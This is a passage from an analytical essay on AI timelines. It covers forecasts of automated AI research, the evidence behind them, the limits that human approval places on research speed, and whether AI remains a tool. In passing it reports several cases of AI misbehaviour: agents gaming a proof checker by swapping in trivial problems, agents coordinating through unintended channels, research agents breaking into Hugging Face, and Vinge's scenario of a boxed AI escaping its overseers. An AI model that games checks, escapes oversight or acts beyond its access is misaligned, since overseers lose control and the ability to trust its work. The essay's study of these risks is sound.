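The figure of 1.7 shocked the AI Futures Project. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. By this measure, AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the group had just judged overall progress to be slower than in the scenario.

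Lifland and colleagues then forecast the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
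| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | Median of February 2027 |

All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The authors want such a slowdown because they don't think companies are ready to build a SAR safely.

The five methods in the table are not independent evidence, because several use numbers from Anthropic and all would give dates that are too early if AI has contributed less than METR thinks.

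The February date is particularly fragile. It comes from keeping only the simulations that match 1.7, which is reasonable if 1.7 is right but discards nearly everything the model predicted three months earlier. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 40 simulations out of 1,000 have a speed-up that large, and that an investigation would report one in 80% of cases where it was real and 10% of cases where it wasn't. The investigation would then report it in 32 of the fast simulations and 96 of the slower ones, so three out of four reports would be wrong. If false reports happened in only 2% of the slower cases, most reports would be right. This is why it matters so much whether readers can check METR's evidence.

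The original model could also have been badly wrong, which would mean 4% was not a sensible starting point. Lifland and colleagues look for mistakes in it but reach no firm conclusion. They don't rely on the February date alone, and their overall forecast is closer to those from the simpler methods.

### Why researchers would have to be ten times faster

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

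Researchers mostly improve software, which is only one source of progress. Suppose software normally provides two-thirds of the growth in effective compute and extra training hardware provides the rest. If hardware keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling total growth means raising software's contribution from two-thirds to five-thirds of the original total, so software has to improve 2.5 times as fast. If software normally provides only half, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.

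Researchers improving software also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally. In the simplest formula, progress is then proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, labour has to become four times as productive to double progress and nine times as productive to triple it.

Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the speed-up needed after several months may be about ten times, though it could be substantially more or less. She notes that this is close to the 12-times speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff.

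A tenfold speed-up in research is much more than ten times as many staff would achieve. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. One researcher with ten days can use each day's results the next day, while ten researchers working at once get in one another's way and repeat work.

If AI already helps this much, the next generation should arrive sooner and help even more. Cotra writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The extrapolation is naive in that it assumes better AI will keep speeding up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

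### Other forecasters' reactions

In November, many people who follow AI closely moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had been well known for arguing that AI would take off slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause until safety and security are much better. Christiano discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

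METR's estimate was also far above the forecast of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was making research labour 1.7 times as productive, far below Cotra's figure of ten.

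Mowshowitz puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He didn't find METR's result very surprising, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He thinks people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have done so earlier. That is fair if the companies' statements were reliable, but the assessment had such an effect partly because outsiders had looked at the data.

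### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks AI explains less of the speedup.

Tadepalli's main alternative explanation is that Anthropic was giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train finished models, but did not rule this out. Tadepalli thinks this is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to let them run more experiments.

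Greenblatt has a formula for this, in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Doubling experiment compute makes software improve 1.37 times as fast. If software provides two-thirds of the company's overall progress, that progress becomes 1.24 times as fast, the figure Tadepalli gives. The next table uses the same assumptions to show how much AI would have to speed up the researchers. It leaves out the effect of using up easy ideas; including it would raise the figures.

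| Overall progress | Experiment compute on its usual trend | Twice the trend | Four times the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 5.3 times | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 2.4 times | 1.3 times | No speed-up needed |

With METR's main estimate and normal growth in computing power, AI must have made researchers several times faster. With twice the usual computing power and the lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, a speed-up of 1.3 times is enough.

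A later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), concludes that AI directly accounts for less than half of the acceleration. But Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiment compute, and his reason for thinking it rose is that raising it would have made sense. METR's staff saw far more internal data than he did, and some of the redacted evidence may deal with this point.

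If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is partly responsible for what the extra experiments achieved. A forecast still needs to separate those gains from the ones AI produces directly, because extra computing power can't keep growing at that rate. A company can double its experiments relative to the trend once or twice by buying chips or taking them from other uses, but it can't do so every few months.

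### How much faster are the researchers?

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers nearly as productive as they report. The reported 12-fold speed-up comes from informal polls on the chat program Slack, where staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Tadepalli had earlier shown that a sevenfold speed-up would explain most of the acceleration, but he now thinks even that is implausible.

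Tadepalli asks what Anthropic would give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour seven times faster is worth as much as having 11 times the experiment compute, so Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute rather than its best models. By a similar calculation, it should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

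OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers correspond to labour about 1.3 times as fast. That would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, well below 1.7.

The survey is better than an emoji poll, because people have to think about a real trade. But it compares the best AI with GPT-5.2, a strong model from December 2025, and METR's comparison period ended two months before that. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast as with no AI, the full speed-up would be about 2. OpenAI's researchers may also have gained less from AI than Anthropic's, or may not have wanted to tell their employer that the company could do without 40% of their colleagues. Tadepalli thinks the true effect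 on progress was slightly larger than 1.12.

Other evidence suggests a higher figure at Anthropic. The company reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive. That holds only if an average line of code is as useful and concise as before, but AI can easily write five lines where a person would have written two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

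People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI, which is a fivefold speed-up. He was tempted to give that number for his work in general, although most of his work isn't like that. He also says that someone who claims to be 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive, which is the same thing. In a review in May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, criticising its small sample, its wording and its limited choice of answers.

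Together, these figures are consistent with almost any speed-up between about 1.3 and 12 times. Cotra's argument depends on a speed-up near the top of that range, and Tadepalli's depends on one near the bottom.

Google DeepMind's recent gains give Tadepalli another reason to doubt that having the best internal AI is the key to fast progress. If it were, Anthropic and OpenAI should be pulling away from companies with weaker models. They seemed to be six months ago, but Google's latest Gemini models have largely caught up on public tests. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. Google also has enormous computing resources, so its recovery fits his view that computing power matters a great deal.

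### From SAR to TED-AI

Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about a SAR in 2027, AI that can do AI research is not necessarily better than top experts at everything else. The AI Futures Model assumes that general abilities improve along with research ability. Its authors described this part of the calculation as "very rough" when they introduced the model. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, so someone who already doubted this assumption has no reason to change their mind.

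A SAR might design excellent training methods and still lack the data to train AI for some other fields. AI learns best from work that a computer can score. AI research offers plenty of such work, but settling labour disputes or running a hospital department offers far less, and much of what experts in those fields know has never been written down. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

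Mowshowitz answers that a company would use a SAR to build better AI, and so would soon have TED-AI. Learning from little data is itself a research problem. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo named it as one of the most plausible obstacles to AGI, along with learning continually on the job. But he expected major advances on both soon after AI began to speed up research dramatically. Human experts show that the problem can be solved, since a good mediator learns from perhaps a few hundred disputes.

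In Lifland and colleagues' forecast, a SAR that arrived in September 2027 would have less than four months to produce TED-AI before 2028. It would need to find better training methods, train a new model with them and perhaps gather data from dozens of professions. The wide range, from 35% to 65%, may partly reflect how little evidence there is about this step.

Tom Davidson, whose simple model the group also used, treats the two questions separately. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks AI will fully automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three links:

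1. More capable AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour produces more research, even without more computing power.
3. More research makes AI more capable.

He now thinks that improving AI adds much more labour than he had believed, because a moderate improvement seems to have produced a large increase in useful work. He has changed his mind much less about whether labour can replace computing power. Progress has doubled without an obvious shortage of computing power, which is evidence against some economists' prediction that one would appear almost immediately. A shortage could still appear later, when AI produces so many ideas that there are too few chips to test most of them. Some algorithmic improvements may also show up only in very large training runs, which no amount of labour can replace.

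Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's contribution still can't dismiss the acceleration. If extra labour didn't cause it, AI must have become easier to improve than he had thought, which would also make an explosion more likely. Tadepalli's later argument allows for another explanation. If experiment compute grew unusually fast, the company could have progressed faster because it used more compute, without any of the three links being stronger than before.

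### What could settle this in 2027

Anthropic could answer one of the main questions by publishing how its experiment compute has grown since 2024, or by letting METR publish it. If the compute has grown at close to the earlier trend, that would rule out Tadepalli's best alternative explanation, but if it has grown several times as fast, METR's 80% was probably too high.

Better measurements of researchers' speed would also help. A company could randomly assign research projects the latest model or an older one, then compare how long the projects take and how good the results are. If the latest model made projects five times as fast, Cotra's estimate would look reasonable. A speedup of 1.3 times over the model from October 2025 would support Tadepalli.

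The two sides also expect different rates of progress. If AI is driving the acceleration and each generation helps more than the last, Anthropic's models should be improving three or four times as fast as the old rate by late 2027. If the speed-up came mainly from extra computing power or a single jump, the pace should stay near twice the old rate or fall back. METR would need harder tests to tell which is happening, because the current ones can't measure much more progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so a clear slowdown in 2027 would count against METR's assessment too.

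A company that has a SAR should recognise it fairly easily, because the company would stop relying on human researchers to choose experiments and would gain little by hiring more of them, except to supervise. Outsiders could learn something from a repeat of Epoch's test. In October 2026, AI could not invent a training method as good as one that people had just published, and a SAR should be able to do so easily. If AI still fails such tests in December 2027, the forecast of a SAR in 2027 will have been wrong.

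Progress on work that computers can't score will show whether a SAR leads quickly to TED-AI. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI should improve at negotiation, management and judging the quality of an argument about as quickly as at programming once research is automated. If AI instead improves quickly at programming and mathematics but hardly at all on METR's judgement tasks, the bottleneck that Tadepalli finds plausible is probably real.

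A deliberate slowdown could leave much of this unresolved. If governments or companies hold back development in early 2027 and no SAR appears, Lifland and colleagues can fairly reply that their forecast assumed no such slowdown.

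## Whether AI could still be a tool when a singularity arrives

Forecasts that expect a singularity soonest depend on AI taking over AI research first. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a common version of this view, in which the world becomes unrecognisable a few years after companies automate AI research. It quotes Cotra, who thinks a population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two.

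If so, AI systems will choose most of the steps in AI research for at least a year or two before the singularity. Claim 3 could still be true, because a tool can choose its own steps as long as a person approves the consequential ones. But people would have to keep approving those steps while research became many times faster.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns against confusing AI that helps with research with AI that can keep improving itself without help. AI that only helps could leave every important decision to people. How much it could speed up the research would then depend on how long people take to decide.

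### The approval bottleneck

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research that people have to approve. If approval takes 10% of the original research time and nobody can speed it up, research can become at most ten times as fast, because a 100-day project would still take 10 days even if AI did everything else instantly. If approval takes 1%, research can become at most a hundred times as fast.

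METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a tenfold limit would not stop it yet. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck because engineers add eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who used to review colleagues' code for an hour a day would now need a full working day to do it with the same care.

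The faster an AI thinks, the more work it forgoes while waiting for human approval. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights have to come one after another, so thinking faster produces them sooner but running more copies of an AI doesn't. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in less than four days. If a reviewer then took a day to approve the next step, the AI would lose enough time to do a hundred days of work at human speed.

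Whether this would prevent a singularity depends on how much people insist on approving. In Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, with *r* at 2, each doubling of software quality needs 1.41 times as much research as the last but takes 0.71 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, with 5.4 months of AI work and 0.6 months (18 days) of human approval. The table gives the length of later doublings, in months, if people approve nothing, review each doubling once for 18 days, or approve every research step.

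| Doubling | No approval | One 18-day review per doubling | Approval of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Seventh | 0.7 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Tenth | 0.2 | 0.8 | 13.8 |
| All ten together | 17.9 | 23.9 | 62.8 |

If people approve every step, each doubling takes less time than the last through the fourth, and then the doublings take longer because reviewers have more research to read. To finish the tenth review in 18 days, the company would need nearly 23 times as many reviewers as at the start.

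With one review per doubling, software still becomes 1,024 times better in two years. No doubling can take less than 18 days, so progress eventually stops accelerating. But at that pace, 20 doublings a year make software about a million times better. This would be a singularity in the sense of change too fast for past experience to be a guide, though not in the sense of infinite progress. An *r* of 2 is at the top of Forethought's range, so a real explosion would probably be slower.

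Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also concludes that people can take part in a self-amplifying process. He treats self-improvement as something a whole research organisation does, including its staff. In his model, gains compound if

χa/σ > 1

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and the other stages of development, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Improvements compound if *a*χ/σ is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. If *a* is 3, σ is 2 and 90% of the gain survives, *a*χ/σ is 1.35. If reviewers are so overloaded that only 60% survives, it is 0.9. A review that delays improvements without losing any slows the process but doesn't change whether improvements compound.

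Human approval is probably not what is preventing an explosion so far. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. After a 16-point rise in the index, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated, but that the true figure is rising.

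### Approving less often

People could avoid most of the bottleneck by setting the goals and approving only the most important results. Anthropic describes a future in which AI does most AI development work while people choose the directions and judge the results, and it believes the industry is probably heading there. If choosing directions takes 5% of the original time, research can become up to twenty times as fast.

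In April 2026, Anthropic tried this on a small scale by giving a group of agents an open question in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. But their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a person still had to judge what the result was worth.

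People are still often better than AI at choosing a direction. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had models propose the next step. Another model rated Claude Mythos Preview's proposal better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time.

When people approve AI's work so rarely, whether it is still a tool depends on the definition. *Keep the Future Human* defines a tool as AI that people can control and use, and AI might meet that definition if people set its goals and can stop its work. Under the stricter definition, where a person approves every consequential step, AI is a tool only if nothing consequential also happens between approvals and the person understands the result well enough to refuse it.

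Anthropic's safety experiment probably met both conditions, since the agents' work affected nobody until researchers had looked at it. But research agents can affect the outside world before anyone looks at their work, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. The work also gets harder to understand as approvals become less frequent. A researcher who used to approve one experiment at a time might have to approve a new AI system that resulted from ten thousand experiments.

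*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that having one AI review another's work is no substitute for human understanding, because nobody has shown that such reviews are adequate. It supports a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Comprehension audits would test whether staff understand the systems they are responsible for. The paper admits that people might cram for an audit, or get an AI to help them answer questions about work they don't understand. It also notes that some research groups want to do without human oversight.

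Even if claim 3 is false, it may be false in AI research for only a short time before a singularity. For example, if companies automated AI research in 2038 and a singularity followed in 2040, people could have approved the important steps in that research until two years before the singularity.

### More capable people

Vinge suggested a route to the singularity in which AI could remain a tool throughout. People might use computers to become superhumanly intelligent themselves, which he called intelligence amplification. The resulting intelligence would be partly a person, who could still make the decisions. Vinge thought this would probably be much easier than building a superhuman AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. His ideas included human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software to help groups think together, and direct connections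 to the brain.

The human part of the team doesn't get much faster. People and computers played chess as teams, and within about a decade the people were mostly adding mistakes. A brain connection might help, but Vinge thought a fast connection might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and he proposed starting with animal embryos. A child born with such a connection in 2030 would be ten years old in 2040. AI is improving much faster than that, so a singularity within fifteen years is unlikely to come from people and AI working as a team.

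Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he wasn't convinced. A reviewer of his essay pointed out that amplification could create a sinister elite. Humans also evolved to compete, sometimes to the death, so Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

### Superintelligence without a single agent

Drexler expects AI research to speed up enormously without any system improving itself. In his model, some AI services develop new algorithms, others use those algorithms to build products, and still others test the products. Together they can improve AI technology recursively, and an agent is one kind of product they might make.

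Drexler accepts that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But he expects people to keep making the strategic ones, because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options, and long-term plans rarely need an answer within seconds. When a plan does need a fast response, people can approve one in advance. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop but allows for immediate retaliation.

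In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this arrangement to the way institutions carry out large projects. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and people choose a plan with help from AI advisers. Specialised systems then carry out small tasks with fixed budgets, while others monitor the results. Drexler thinks today's AI agents are developing in this direction, because developers mostly use them to organise particular tasks.

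Drexler thinks, however, that AI research itself needs very little human oversight, and that people could guide and monitor it from outside without slowing it. Many research steps would then take effect without anyone's approval. He could still call the system a tool if those steps had no consequences until someone used the results in a product, like the coding agent that works on a copy of the software overnight. If they had consequences before then, the system would not be a tool in the sense of claim 3.

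Vinge had already criticised Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman AI and examine its results before using them. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge thought that over several such years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to an escape.

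Separate services partly address this, because a system that works on one ten-minute task and then shuts down has far less opportunity to plan an escape. But the services have to remain separate. Genewein and colleagues report that when ordinary methods fail, groups of agents have repeatedly started to coordinate and look for other ways to reach their goals, sometimes through channels nobody meant them to have.

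They also describe an experiment that gives Drexler some support. Researchers had a group of agents prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. But some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters. Drexler wants this kind of check, but AI systems would do the checking, so it would not put a person in charge of the decisions.

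Commercial demand is also a problem, because some customers will want an AI they can tell to make money and then leave alone, and a collection of narrow services is not a full substitute.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed a stricter design called Scientist AI and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI would build theories to explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but it would not act or pursue goals, so it would be a tool under almost any definition. If a doctor asked which of two drugs was more likely to help a patient, it would give a probability for each and leave the choice to the doctor.

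It would also be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and carry out each answer, which is the kind of loop that turned chatbots into agents. The economic pressures towards agents would give people a reason to do so.

Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI to make agents safer. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. This might prevent many accidents, but if no person reviews its judgements, Scientist AI and the agent together are an autonomous decision-maker.

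### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as normal technology depends less on how developers design AI than on how people adopt and control it. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and safety rules slow the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. On this view, a hospital with very capable AI in 2040 could still have doctors making the important decisions.

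This supports claim 3 mainly by making claim 2 less likely. If AI changes the world no faster than the internet did, AI may well still be a tool in 2041, but there will not have been a singularity. Narayanan allows for a possible break with this pattern, and the singularity in the common view requires one. The framework therefore gives little reason to think AI would still be a tool when a singularity arrives.

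The main objection is that a singularity could arrive before hospitals adopt AI, because it would only require a few AI companies to adopt AI quickly in their own research, which they are already doing. Anthropic agrees that the rest of the world could take much longer. Even if AI research became fully automatic, it would still take decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. Most people could therefore still experience AI as a normal technology for some time after it had stopped being a tool inside the companies that make it.

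### Ability, permission and reliance

A forecast that AI will "make its own decisions by 2035" could refer to the date when AI can make the decisions well enough, when someone permits it to make them alone, or when people in practice stop checking them. Cunningham and colleagues make part of this distinction when they write that being able to automate research does not mean anyone has automated it, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed. The forecasts of a SAR in 2027 are about what AI will be able to do.

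Software releases show how the date AI stops being a tool could differ from the date of a singularity. Anthropic has good evidence that Claude's ability is improving. On the most open-ended programming tasks, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude did the scoring. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken a person two to three days.

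Permission depends on the company's rules. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now checks every proposed change to the company's software before it is added. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, claude.ai. That makes it a useful addition to human review, but on this evidence, a company relying on it alone would miss most serious bugs.

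Reliance is harder to observe. Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have been correcting Claude and taking over from it less often, even on complex tasks. This may be because Claude makes fewer mistakes, because they check its work less carefully, or both. Planting bugs for the engineers to find would help show which.

An invented company that makes booking software for hotels shows why the difference matters. At the end of 2026, an engineer approves every release.

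| Year | What happens | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI's releases cause no more failures than the engineers' own | AI is able to decide |
| 2028 | Releases rise from 5 to 40 a day, and engineers approve most of them within seconds | People stop checking |
| 2030 | The company lets AI release software without approval | AI has permission to decide |

AI stops being a tool when people stop checking it or when someone lets it act alone, whichever happens first. In practice, this happens in 2028, when the engineers no longer know what they are approving, although AI is still a tool until 2030 according to the company's rules. It would have remained a tool, however good it became, if the engineers had kept reading every release carefully.

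People can also give AI systems authority before the systems can use it well. *Three AI Futures* criticizes companies and government agencies for putting automated systems in charge of customer service when those systems can handle only a few kinds of request and make no exceptions. Customers often struggle to reach a person. These systems got the authority to turn people away long before they could judge unusual cases well.

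### Laws and slowdowns

Laws mostly affect what AI is allowed to do. A country could require a doctor to sign every diagnosis even as AI kept getting better at reading scans. Liability can also lead companies to require human approval. If an insurer refuses to cover software that no engineer has approved, the booking company will keep its approval rule after 2030. But its engineers could approve each release in two seconds, so the rule would not necessarily keep AI a tool.

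A company can also withhold permission, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In its first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious security flaws. The restriction kept most companies from using the model but did not make it less capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration also reacted to Mythos, despite having previously favoured light regulation, and they take this as a reason to expect political barriers to matter more.

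Some restrictions do delay ability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Fewer data centres mean less computing power for training and experiments, unless developers build elsewhere. A pause in training large models would also delay ability, while a ban on using finished models without supervision would mainly delay permission.

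Delaying permission for AI to make decisions, without delaying its capabilities, can lead to a sudden change later. Suppose governments ban unsupervised software releases by AI from 2028 to 2033 while AI keeps improving. When the ban ends, companies could hand over in a few months the decisions they would otherwise have handed over during those five years. A forecaster who looked only at how much AI was deciding in 2032 would badly underestimate the change that followed.

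A rule that people must approve every step of AI research would affect both when a singularity came and whether AI was still a tool at that point. In the example with ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement takes 63 months under such a rule instead of 18. AI research that would have transformed the world by 2036 might then do so around 2040, with people still approving the important steps. This outcome is close to the common view, but every leading company would have to accept a large delay.

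Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks another company would take the lead if it paused alone. An agreement would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. It would also need a way to detect violations, which is hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.
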